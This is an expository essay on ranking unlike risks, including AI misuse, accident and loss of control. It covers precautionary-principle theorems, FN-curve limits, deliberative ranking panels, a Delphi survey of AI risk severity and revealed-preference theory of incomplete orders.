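For that pair, one condition makes Y acceptable and the other rules it out. Peterson's original theorem also needed a complete and transitive order and a dominance condition. His Archimedean condition required an increase in one likelihood to exactly offset another. Stewart needs a single pair in which the riskier policy is acceptable, whatever the reason.

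The proof is so short that it mostly exposes a disagreement that was already there. Someone who gives catastrophe absolute priority will deny that any such pair exists, as the catastrophe-first ranking implies. That denial is hard to sustain. Stefánsson gives the example of AI research, which plausibly adds a non-negligible chance of catastrophe but which most people support because it promises fewer traffic deaths and more accurate diagnoses. Anyone who thinks supporting it is at least permissible has accepted the trade-off condition, provided the added chance counts as "sufficient".

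### Deep uncertainty and incommensurable values

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objected that Peterson's theorems don't cover the cases where people want to use the principle. Peterson's conditions compare outcomes, so they apply only when someone can list the possible outcomes. But precaution may matter most when nobody can, as was the case before chlorofluorocarbons were found to damage the ozone layer.

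Stewart replies that the outcomes may be provisional and loosely described, and that his likelihood comparisons allow for every degree of probabilistic uncertainty, including when no probability distribution is ruled out. He doubts that the principle has any interesting use if nobody can specify the outcomes at all. Stewart's reply covers L, which has a clear outcome but an unclear probability. It is less helpful for AI harms that nobody has yet imagined, and Stefánsson concedes that his own theorems don't extend to people who can't compare likelihoods at all.

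Boyer-Kassem's other main objection is about value. He argues that catastrophes are singled out because no ordinary benefit can make up for one, and that Peterson's Archimedean condition simply rules this out. He also thinks it is unfair to assume in general that an economic gain in one place can balance lives lost in another.

Stewart answers that an option can be acceptable without being better than the alternative or equal to it. A government that finds two policies incommensurable may regard both as acceptable, including the one with the higher chance of catastrophe, and that alone satisfies the trade-off condition. Boyer-Kassem seems right about the source of the conflict, but incommensurability doesn't remove it, because a government that is allowed to choose the more dangerous policy has already departed from strict precaution.

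Boyer-Kassem also found a flaw in Peterson's principle, which compares options by only the most likely fatal outcome of each. He imagines a team sent to repair a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one method has a 10% chance of killing the team in a single way, and another could kill them in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 4% chance. Under the principle, the team should compare 10% with 4% and choose the second method, even though it is twice as likely to kill them. If an analyst counts the five ways as one outcome, the team should choose the first method instead.

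Stewart and Stefánsson both avoid the problem by applying the principle only where each option has a single catastrophic outcome. The problem remains for anyone who compiles a list of AI risks, because dividing "loss of control" into five entries makes each one look less likely than "misuse" listed as a single entry.

### A weaker precautionary rule

Stewart suggests applying trade-offs first and precaution second. His rule has two stages:

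1. Keep only the options that have the best expected result under at least one admissible probability.
2. Among those, choose the option whose worst expected result is least bad.

The second stage compares worst cases, as Gilboa and colleagues did for choices that someone must make. Suppose a government had to accept either M or L. Either could have fewer expected deaths, depending on the chance of L, so both pass the first stage. The highest expected death toll is 20,000 for M and a million for L, so the government accepts M. If it knew the exact chance of L, the rule would simply minimise expected harm.

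This approach is precautionary without giving catastrophe absolute priority, and it seems a reasonable guide to a single decision. But it doesn't rank risks, as another invented case shows. One of two AI systems has a flaw that will kill a million people, and the chance that the first system has the flaw could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. A third system has a known 60% chance of killing a million.

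| System | Lowest expected deaths | Highest expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Second | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Third | 600,000 | 600,000 |

At every admissible probability, at least one of the first two systems has at most 500,000 expected deaths, so the third drops out in the first stage and the other two are both acceptable. But if the second system is withdrawn, the third passes the first stage, because it beats the first system whenever that system is more than 60% likely to be the flawed one. It then wins the second stage with 600,000 against 990,000. Withdrawing the second system therefore makes the first unacceptable, which can't happen if an official always picks the best options from a fixed ranking.

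Supporters of strict precaution may prefer to reverse the stages and avoid catastrophe first. Stewart notes a more general complaint about both versions, that a vast gain in safety should justify some sacrifice elsewhere, and vice versa. He knows of no precise and coherent rule that captures this idea.

### Frequency–fatality limits

Regulators of industrial hazards often set limits that tighten as accidents get larger, without giving any accident absolute priority. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the usual form:

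F(n) ≤ C / n^α

Here F(n) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people, C sets the overall strictness and α sets how fast the limit tightens as deaths increase. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer when α is 1 and a hundred times rarer when α is 2. TU Delft attributes the stricter limit to public aversion to losing many people at once. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, charts of this kind are the most widely used criteria among jurisdictions that explicitly consider risk in decisions about dams.

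Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that these limits can give unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. They measure how intolerable a system is by

v = the highest value of F(n) · n^α / C over all n

and a system is tolerable if v is at most 1. For a risk with one possible death toll, v is proportional to its chance times the toll to the power α, the same as Fishburn's measure with α as the exponent k.

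When systems can have accidents of several sizes, two systems can have the same v but different average death tolls, because v depends only on the size at which a system comes closest to its limit or exceeds it most. Suppose the limit on accidents that kill n or more people is 1/n a year. A system that kills exactly 10 people once every ten years has a v of 1 and averages one death a year. A system that reaches the limit at every size from 1 to 100 deaths also has a v of 1 but averages about five deaths a year.

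In *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, Evans and Høj (2023) illustrate the inconsistency with two systems. The limit for both together is the sum of their separate limits.

| System | Accidents | Limit | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 deaths, 0.1 a year | 1/n | 1 |
| 2 | 100 deaths, 0.01 a year | 1/n | 1 |
| Both together | Both of the above | 2/n | 0.55 |

Each system is only just tolerable alone, but together they are comfortably within the limit. The combined frequency of accidents with at least 10 deaths is 0.11, and 0.11 × 10 / 2 is 0.55. The operator could make both kinds of accident 80% more frequent and the two systems together would still pass, at 0.99, although each would fail separately with a v of 1.8.

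A regulator could reply that it assesses each plant separately and doesn't let operators combine them. That stops the manipulation, but the verdict still depends on what counts as one system. A plant is a single physical site, whereas an AI model may run inside thousands of products, so a regulator could apply the limit to the model, its developer or each product.

A better defence is that the limit was meant to be only part of the decision. In the framework Risktec describes, only extraordinary circumstances could justify a risk above the upper limit. Operators must still reduce risks in a band below that limit, unless doing so is impracticable or costs far too much. Using a crude limit as an outer boundary does less damage than using it to compare one risk with another.

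Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, or average harm. An analyst using this method can still count a thousand deaths in one accident as worse than a thousand separate deaths by giving large accidents extra weight, for example by squaring the death toll. But someone must choose the weight, which determines how many small accidents count as much as one large one.

### Where catastrophe begins

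A rule that puts catastrophe first needs a line between catastrophes and lesser harms. Any of the invented risks can rank first, depending on where that line is.

| Lowest death toll that counts as a catastrophe | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | A, M, L |
| 1 million | M, L, A |
| 100 million | L, M, A |

If the line moves from 1 million deaths to 1,000,001, M stops being a possible catastrophe and falls below L. Stefánsson mainly objects to this kind of jump. He imagines a government about to reject a pandemic lockdown because the economic gain from staying open outweighs the harm from the expected number of intensive-care patients, which is one patient short of a catastrophe. An unreliable adviser then predicts one more patient. There is some chance that he is right, so under this kind of ranking no economic gain can now justify staying open.

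Stefánsson argues that a vague line leads either to cycles or to paralysis, in which every option is forbidden. The jump is easier to accept where the harm changes abruptly. Hospitals must start rationing intensive-care beds when they run out, and extinction differs from a narrow escape in a way that a million deaths doesn't differ from a million and one. Developers who set capability thresholds for AI models also have to look for such abrupt changes.

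A catastrophe-first ranking needs a separate threshold for the loss of self-government. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) extend the catastrophe-first model to "ethical catastrophes", so the harm need not consist of deaths. But an official would have to decide whether self-government has ended in a country that still holds elections while an AI-run army ignores the winners, and whether the loss must be permanent to count as a catastrophe or fifty years is enough.

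Suppose the official counts an outcome as a catastrophe if it kills at least 10 million people in one event or permanently ends self-government in one country. G, the 0.1% chance that AI systems permanently replace an elected government, now ranks above M, although M has 20,000 expected deaths and G has none. G and L can't be ranked against each other, because 0.1% lies within L's probability range.

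The two lines also bring back the exchange rate. A 0.1% chance of crossing either line counts the same, so the official in effect treats one country's permanent loss of self-government as equal in seriousness to 10 million deaths, and also to 100 million. Steel and Bartha's *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023) extends the model to several catastrophes that can happen together, but, as Stefánsson describes it, the model treats them all as equally bad. Ranking one kind of catastrophe wholly above the other would avoid equating them, but then the smallest difference in the chance of 10 million deaths would outweigh any chance of losing self-government, or the reverse.

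Extinction is the most defensible single threshold for catastrophe, because it comes closest to being all or nothing. But none of M, A, L and G includes extinction, so all four would tie on the chance of catastrophe. Lesser harms would then have to decide their order, with the same gaps as before.

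## How panels have ranked unlike risks

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency published *Unfinished Business*, for which about 75 of its staff ranked 31 environmental problems. They drew up four lists, for cancer, other damage to health, ecological damage and welfare losses such as damaged property, and did not merge them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later developed a procedure that lets officials or members of the public put risks of different kinds into one order without first agreeing on an exchange rate between kinds of harm.

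### The Carnegie Mellon method

*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a procedure in which experts prepare the materials and other people do the ranking.

1. Experts decide which risks to include and how to group them.
2. They choose the attributes on which the risks differ, such as expected deaths, long-term illness, how well scientists understand the risk and how far people can control their own exposure.
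3. They describe each risk on a summary sheet. Every sheet gives the same attributes in the same layout, with ranges where the figures are uncertain.
4. Each participant studies the sheets and ranks the risks privately, judging each one as a whole.
5. Each participant also says how much weight each attribute deserves, and the organisers calculate a second ranking from the weights.
6. Participants discuss the risks in small groups, agree on a group ranking, compare it with the one derived from the group's weights, and revise it if they wish.
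7. Each participant ranks the risks privately once more, so that anyone who disagrees with the group can show it.

The second ranking can reveal a trade-off that someone overlooked when judging each risk as a whole, and the first can reveal a mistake in the weights, which are easy to get wrong. Suppose the organisers score every attribute from 0 for the lowest value on the list to 100 for the highest, and a participant weights the death toll at 60% and the chance of harm at 40%. If M and A are the only risks on the list, M scores 60 and A scores 40.

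Adding L, with its chance set at 0.1% for this calculation, stretches the scale for deaths to 100 million, so M's score for deaths drops from 100 to about 1. L totals 60, A still totals 40 and M totals about 2, which puts M below A. To keep M above A, the participant would have to make deaths about a hundred times as important relative to chance, to match the wider range. A participant who still puts M above A when judging each risk as a whole will at least notice that something has gone wrong.

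### What the ranking studies found

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001), Morgan, DeKay and colleagues tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to pupils at a fictional middle school. The full set had 22 risks, including school buses, team sports, radon and lightning.

The rankings that individuals and groups gave to whole risks were reasonably consistent with the rankings derived from weights. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, and participants were satisfied with the results. Consistency and agreement were both lower for a set of risks that the researchers called high-variance.

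Researchers usually measure this kind of consistency with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Two lists can have a high correlation and still differ in important ways. If the top hazard on a list of ten falls to fifth and the next four each move up one place, the correlation between the old and new lists is still 0.88.

Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004) extended the method to environmental damage in *Ecological Risk Ranking*. Over three sessions, 23 laypeople ranked 10 hazards in an invented county in the American Midwest, using sheets with 20 attributes. The two kinds of ranking were again reasonably consistent. Participants generally gave health and safety attributes more weight than environmental ones, but they weighted some environmental attributes above some health and safety ones. Agreement among participants grew during the exercise. The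 researchers suggest that the sheets and discussion corrected misconceptions and helped people work out what they valued. Hours of discussion may also simply have brought participants' views closer together.

The homeland-security work is closest to the problem of ranking AI risks, because it covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents and natural disasters. *Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) contains sheets on ten hazards, including hurricanes, pandemic influenza, terrorist bombings and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Lundberg and Willis then applied the deliberative procedure to such hazards in *Deliberative Risk Ranking to Inform Homeland Security Strategic Planning* (2016).

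These studies show that people can rank fairly unlike risks in a stable order, but not that the order is right. A participant bases both rankings on the same sheets, so a wrong figure on a sheet distorts both. If the sheet for L gave its chance as a tenth of the true value, a panel could agree completely and still rank L too low. Agreement between people also doesn't rule out a bias they share.

In the 2001 findings, the managers' rankings were similar even though they did not always agree on which attributes mattered most. This can easily happen when one risk causes more deaths, injuries and illness than another, because every set of positive weights then gives the same order. M, A and L have no such pattern, so a good record on school hazards is weak evidence of how well a panel would handle those three.

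### How grouping changes a list

The first step of the method can determine much of the result before anyone ranks the risks. Suppose M's 2% chance consists of a 1.2% chance of a biological attack and a 0.8% chance of a cyberattack. Either attack would kill a million people, and at most one of them will happen. Suppose also that new evidence has fixed the chance of L at 0.015%.

| How the list treats misuse | Order by expected deaths |
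|---|---|
| One entry | Misuse 20,000; loss of control 15,000; accident 5,000 |
| Two entries | Loss of control 15,000; biological misuse 12,000; cyber misuse 8,000; accident 5,000 |

Misuse tops the first list. The second list uses the same estimates but splits misuse into two parts, both of which rank below loss of control. Both lists are complete and transitive. If loss of control were also split, into parts with 9,000 and 6,000 expected deaths, biological misuse would rank first.

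In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (2000), Morgan, Florig and colleagues describe what makes a good set of categories. Each risk should fall into exactly one category, and the categories should fit the way agencies are organised, treat the interests of different groups fairly, and be simple and few enough for people to work with. They also warn of a "lamp-post" effect, in which analysts divide well-understood risks more finely than poorly understood ones. AI risks seem especially prone to this, because analysts can name many kinds of misuse from past cases but have no comparable record of ways people permanently lose control of AI. A list based on available knowledge will tend to split misuse into several risks but keep loss of control as one, and so place loss of control higher in the ranking.

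Dividing a category of risk can change where it ranks. An analyst who ranks by expected deaths can correct for this by publishing totals as well as parts, since expected deaths add up. This is harder with panels, because dividing a category can also change people's estimates. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described experiments in which the probabilities people gave to the parts of an event added up to more than the probability they gave to the whole event. Experts asked separately about biological and cyber misuse might therefore give figures that add up to more than their figure for misuse as a whole.

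No way of dividing the risks is neutral, but some are more useful than others. Screening orders for synthetic DNA does nothing to stop malware, so an agency choosing between safeguards has good reason to list biological and cyber misuse separately. It should then divide loss of control the same way, by the measures that would reduce it.

### The 2026 Delphi study

The largest attempt to rank AI risks, by Saeri and colleagues, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questionnaire several times without meeting. Between rounds they see a summary of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them, and may change their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, the last eight months before the Hugging Face break-in. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

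For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this first for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks. A risk's mean severity is the average of the levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by these probabilities. The table gives the five highest means.

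| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons & cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" means that those who own powerful AI gain a growing share of wealth and influence. "False information" covers only what AI systems generate or spread inadvertently.

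AI misalignment is outside the top five by mean severity. The experts gave it a 9% chance of catastrophe in a scenario where governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. That was 8 percentage points lower than under business as usual, so the business-as-usual figure must have been about 17%.

Three of the 24 entries correspond roughly to misuse (weapons & cyberattacks), accident (false information) and loss of control (AI misalignment). Weapons & cyberattacks scores higher than false information on both mean severity and chance of catastrophe. False information has a higher mean severity than AI misalignment but a lower chance of catastrophe, so the panel's ordering of accident and loss of control depends on which measure is used.

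The means of the top five risks differ by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale, whereas precautions lowered every risk's mean by at least 0.36. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary for general readers, names dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization as the most severe, although power centralization is only 0.02 behind them.

All five intervals for the chance of catastrophe include the range from 16.9% to 18.1%, but overlap doesn't prove that two averages are equal. A rough calculation that treats the two groups of raters as separate puts the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information at 2 to 15 points, so that difference may be real. By the same calculation, most of the other gaps could be due to chance.

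These intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues point out that the percentages summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

Precautions also change the order. They reduce the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics to 7%, below misalignment at 9%. Dangerous capabilities and weapons & cyberattacks each fall to 12%, the same as environmental harm, which was not among the five most severe under business as usual. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the precautions only briefly, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

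### A severity scale for ten kinds of harm

The study compared deaths with money and political freedom using a rubric, a table that defines each severity level for ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten kinds appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
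| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths or injuries | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Each row treats different kinds of harm as roughly equal. The rows rate election interference as no worse than nonfatal injuries, and an authoritarian takeover as comparable to a loss of $100 million. Saeri and colleagues doubt that the entries in a row are equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of more than 1 million.

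The exchange rate between deaths and money also changes from row to row. The threshold for "substantial" is one death or $1 million in losses. The threshold for "catastrophic" is 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which works out to $100,000 per death. In the first draft of the rubric, the financial threshold for "catastrophic" was $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The researchers raised it after a trial with six experts, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

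MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm at the highest level any of those harms reached. A disaster that kills 90 people and costs $90 million is therefore "substantial", as it would be if it did only one of these.

The rubric works badly for the invented risks. M's million deaths and A's ten thousand are both "severe", as is G's outcome, in which AI systems permanently replace one country's elected government. L's outcome is "catastrophic". If nothing happens when these outcomes don't occur, A has a mean severity of 2.5, M has 1.06 and L has at most 1.04. A therefore ranks well above M and L, although it has the fewest expected deaths of the three.

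The rubric has no column for some harms. One of the 24 entries was AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems might suffer or be wronged, and the instructions told experts to use the human rights column and adjust it. One expert thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but that if AI systems could suffer, the harm might be many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and warned against taking its low rating to mean that it is unimportant.

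Experts also understood some entries differently, so their average rating may not answer the question any of them had in mind. One gave a low rating to AI systems that nobody can interpret, reasoning that the resulting harms belonged under other headings, while another blamed such systems for deaths from misdiagnosis and plane crashes. A third asked whether to count all the harm from biased systems or only what they add to the harm people would do without them.

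### Who supplied the order

Experts rated severity only in their own fields, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the lack of transparency in AI systems. At most 34 people could have rated all 24 risks. The average expert claimed expertise in about eight of them.

So the order comes mainly from comparing the averages of different groups, and it can contradict every individual expert. Suppose optimists give risk X a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and risk Y a 5% chance, while pessimists give X 30% and Y 25%. Every expert thinks X is more likely to end in catastrophe. But if 80 optimists and 20 pessimists rate X, its average is 14%, and if 20 optimists and 80 pessimists rate Y, its average is 21%, so Y ranks higher.

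Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own fields, and that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than other experts. There is no evidence that either happened in the study. If everyone exaggerated every risk by the same factor, the order by chance of catastrophe would stay the same, but uneven exaggeration could change it. The data are public, so an analyst could test whether it did by comparing two risks using only the experts who rated both.

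An average can also hide disagreement among experts. In comments on misalignment, some called it implausible with current kinds of AI system, while others considered it unlikely but thought it could become catastrophic very quickly. Saeri and colleagues report that, on severity, experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes. If half the raters had put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and half at 32%, the average would have been 17%, an estimate none of them had given.

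The question about top concerns avoids the problem of different raters because every expert chose from the whole list. Weapons & cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it. Power centralization followed with 23.5%, then deliberate disinformation with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6% each. Competitive dynamics and false information are in the top five by severity but not in the top five concerns.

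Overreliance on AI ranked 8th by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the rubric may not capture everything that worries the experts, which could help explain the gap. The study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, but none of the ten kinds of harm is psychological. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates reported incidents on a related scale, adds a category for psychological harm.

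### Rescoring the top five

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates mean severity on a scale where the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" is no bigger than the step from "negligible" to "minor". Readers can change the score for "catastrophic" by multiplying the change by each risk's chance of catastrophe and adding the result to that risk's mean. For example, power centralization has an 18.0% chance of catastrophe, so scoring "catastrophic" as 10 instead of 5 adds 5 × 18.0%, or 0.90, to its mean.

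| Score for "catastrophic" | Resulting order of the five |
|---|---|
| 4.1 | Competitive dynamics 3.34; false information 3.32; power centralization 3.31; dangerous capabilities and weapons & cyberattacks 3.30 |
| 5 | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weapons & cyberattacks 3.49; power centralization 3.47; false information 3.44 |
| 10 | Dangerous capabilities 4.57; weapons & cyberattacks 4.54; power centralization 4.37; competitive dynamics 4.32; false information 4.08 |

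False information climbs from fifth to second when the top level scores 4.1, and competitive dynamics drops from joint first to fourth when the top level scores 10. The rubric's amounts support a large step at the top. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the "severe" band for money is $1 billion and the middle of the "catastrophic" band is $1 trillion. With spacing that wide, the order of the five risks depends only on the chance of catastrophe, and misalignment, at about 17%, rises above false information. MIT's *Delphi findings*, the project's page of interactive charts, sorts risks by this chance by default, but readers can switch to the mean. The default is the better guide to expected harm measured in deaths or money.

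Stochastic dominance can show which pairs of risks keep their order whatever increasing numbers are assigned to the harm levels. One risk dominates another if its chance of harm at or above each level is at least as high. The mean level equals 1 plus the chances of harm at or above levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a dominant risk's lead in the mean is at least as large as its lead in the chance of catastrophe.

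Weapons & cyberattacks has a mean 0.05 higher than false information and a chance of catastrophe 8.2 percentage points (0.082) higher. Its other three chances must therefore add up to about 0.03 less than those for false information, so false information is higher on at least one of them and neither risk dominates.

The same test covers all ten pairs. The risk with the higher chance of catastrophe comes first in each row.

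| Pair | Lead in mean | Lead in chance of catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics | 0.00 | 0.049 | Unranked |
| Dangerous capabilities, weapons & cyberattacks | 0.00 | 0.005 | Dominance possible |
| Dangerous capabilities, power centralization | 0.02 | 0.035 | Unranked |
| Dangerous capabilities, false information | 0.05 | 0.087 | Unranked |
| Weapons & cyberattacks, competitive dynamics | 0.00 | 0.044 | Unranked |
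| Weapons & cyberattacks, power centralization | 0.02 | 0.030 | Dominance barely possible |
| Weapons & cyberattacks, false information | 0.05 | 0.082 | Unranked |
| Power centralization, competitive dynamics | −0.02 | 0.014 | Unranked |
| Power centralization, false information | 0.03 | 0.052 | Unranked |
| Competitive dynamics, false information | 0.05 | 0.038 | Dominance possible |

Rounding could change each lead in the mean by up to 0.01, so dominance remains possible in the second row and, just barely, in the sixth. The other seven unranked pairs stay unranked whatever the rounding. At most three of the ten pairs therefore have an order that doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered, and that count treats the panel's averages as exact. False information and misalignment are also unranked, because false information has the higher mean but misalignment has the higher chance of catastrophe.

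How risks are grouped could also change the order of the top five. Saeri and colleagues note that weapons & cyberattacks covers everything from national autonomous weapons programmes to lone actors misusing ordinary AI tools. If this category consisted of two independent parts equally likely to end in catastrophe, its 21% chance would mean about 11% for each part, lower than for any other risk in the top five.

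## Whether choices can ground comparisons across categories

The Delphi experts' ranking depended partly on how the researchers numbered the levels of harm. Economists often prefer to observe what people choose instead of asking them questions. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed what became the theory of revealed preference, which holds that someone who picks X when they could have had Y shows that they prefer X. An observer who sees enough choices can then rank the options.

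Governments and companies regularly make choices that affect AI risks, and these choices might provide comparisons that panels could not. But the choices are between policies, so ranking the risks themselves would require a further inference.

### Sen's properties α and β

Suppose an agency can afford only one of three safeguards. Screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA, inspection means testing AI products for faults before sale, and containment means building test environments that AI agents can't escape. A choice function C gives the acceptable safeguards on each menu, and there may be more than one.

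The economist Amartya Sen identified two properties that a choice function may have. Stewart states them for any menus S and T, where T contains everything in S.

| Property | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| α | S ∩ C(T) ⊆ C(S) | An acceptable option stays acceptable when other options drop out |
| β | If X and Y are in C(S) and X is in C(T), then Y is in C(T) | If two options are both acceptable and the menu grows, both stay acceptable or neither does |

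An agency violates α if it accepts only containment from a menu of screening and containment, but only screening when inspection is added to the menu. It violates β if it accepts both screening and containment from the shorter menu, but only screening from the longer one.

A choice function satisfies α and β exactly when there is a complete and transitive relation under which the acceptable options on any menu are those at least as good as every other option on it. Choosing the best options from a fixed ranking plainly satisfies both properties, which proves one direction of the theorem. To prove the other, let X ≽ Y mean that X is acceptable when only X and Y are available.

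1. The relation is complete, because every menu has at least one acceptable option.
2. It is also transitive. Suppose X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, and put all three on one menu. If Z is acceptable there, then by α it is acceptable against Y alone. So is Y, and β then makes Y acceptable among the three. If Y is acceptable among the three, the same reasoning makes X acceptable. Something must be acceptable, so X is, and by α it is acceptable against Z alone.
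3. The relation reproduces the choices. By α, an acceptable option on any menu is at least as good as each of the others. Conversely, suppose X is at least as good as everything on a menu where Z is acceptable. By α, Z is acceptable against X alone. So is X, and β makes X acceptable on the whole menu.

Economists often combine α and β in a single condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference.

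The theorem assumes that the observer knows the choice made from every menu. Three safeguards give four menus of two or more options, but 24 safeguards, one for each risk in the Delphi study, would give 16,777,191. An agency makes a few such choices a year, and its information and budget change between them, so its record will usually fit many different orders.

### Sen's objection

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues that it is confused to test choices for consistency with one another, because nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

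An example from Luce and the mathematician Howard Raiffa shows why. A diner orders chicken when the menu offers chicken or steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. This switch violates α, but it makes sense if the diner trusts only a good cook with steak and takes frog's legs as a sign of a good cook. An agency that switches from containment to screening when a third option appears may have a similar reason. The third option might be an emergency vaccine stockpile, which the security services propose only when they suspect that someone is preparing a biological attack.

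A norm can have the same effect. Suppose a minister never picks the most intrusive measure on a list. The minister picks voluntary testing over compulsory licensing when those are the only options, but picks licensing when a ban on large models is added.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, reply to Sen with what they call norm-conditional rationalizability. An observer first removes the options that a norm forbids, then asks whether the choices among the rest fit an order. In the minister's case, the first list then contains only testing, and the second contains testing and licensing. The choices fit an order that places licensing above testing.

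This repairs the formal theory, but much of Sen's point still holds because the observer has to learn the norm from something other than the choices. An observer who saw only the first choice and didn't know the norm would conclude that the minister prefers testing to licensing, when the minister actually prefers licensing.

### What a forced choice hides

If a preference is just a choice, anyone who has to choose automatically satisfies completeness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead treat a preference as a judgement that explains a choice. On that view, a person can choose between two options without judging either to be better.

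Suppose an institute wants to study the most serious risk it can. It ranks M above M⁻, the slightly less likely version of M, but can't rank either against L on the evidence it has. It has to choose one risk from each pair, and it tosses a coin when it has no ranking. The four results below are equally likely.

| M or L? | M⁻ or L? | M or M⁻? | What an observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | M⁻ | M | M, then M⁻, then L |
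| M | L | M | M, then L, then M⁻ |
| L | L | M | L, then M, then M⁻ |
| L | M⁻ | M | A cycle |

Three times out of four, the observer wrongly concludes that the institute has a complete order. The rest of the time, the observer concludes that the institute's preferences are intransitive, although its partial order is transitive.

In *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, Danan explains that if preferences are complete, choosing X over Y shows that the chooser likes X at least as much as Y, although it can be hard to tell whether the two are tied. If preferences may be incomplete, the choice no longer shows this, because the chooser may not rank X and Y at all.

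### Telling indecision from indifference

Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that the preferences behind people's choices need not be complete, contrary to a common belief among economists. They relax the weak axiom of revealed preference and show that an observer may be able to tell whether someone is indifferent or can't decide.

The test is how the two options fare against others. If a chooser is indifferent between them, swapping one for the other on any menu does not change which other options are acceptable. If both are acceptable when offered together but they fare differently against a third option, the chooser is indecisive.

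The institute finds M and L both acceptable when they are offered together. M⁻ separates them because it is acceptable against L but not against M, so the institute is indecisive between M and L. Its choices satisfy α but violate β, because M⁻ and L are both acceptable as a pair, but when M is added to the menu, L remains acceptable and M⁻ does not.

An agency can lose β and still keep a useful property that Stewart discusses, path independence:

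C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T))

An agency with this property can have one team shortlist safeguards against misuse and another shortlist safeguards against loss of control. Choosing from the combined shortlists gives the same result as choosing from the full list. An agency has this property if it accepts every option that no other option outranks in a partial order, so it can divide the work this way without a complete ranking.

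Eliaz and Ok's test works only if there is a suitable third option. If A were the only other risk, the institute would treat M and L alike on every menu, because both outrank A, and its choices could not show whether M and L were unranked or tied. Eliaz and Ok therefore assume that the underlying order is "regular", which means, roughly, that some third option separates any unranked pair. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this assumption adds no restriction if the only aim is to explain a set of choices. However, two institutes with different orders could make exactly the same choices, so an observer cannot always infer the order from the choices.

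The observer must also know every option a person finds acceptable, and most choices show only one. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let people select as many options as they wanted. Each of 138 people saw 50 menus of two, three or four gift-card pairs, each pair worth £20. At the end, each person received a reward from one menu picked at random. Someone who had selected only some of the pairs on that menu could choose any one of them, but lost part of a cash payment if they chose a pair they had not selected. Someone who had selected every pair got one at random. This made it risky to select a pair they liked less.

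When a menu had two options, people selected both 16% of the time. For 100 of the 138 people, discarding at most 15 of their 50 choices left choices that fit a complete and transitive order exactly. Of those people's orders, 83% contained at least one tie. But Gerasimou's design assumes that people have a complete order, so if someone selected both options because they couldn't decide, it would record them as indifferent.

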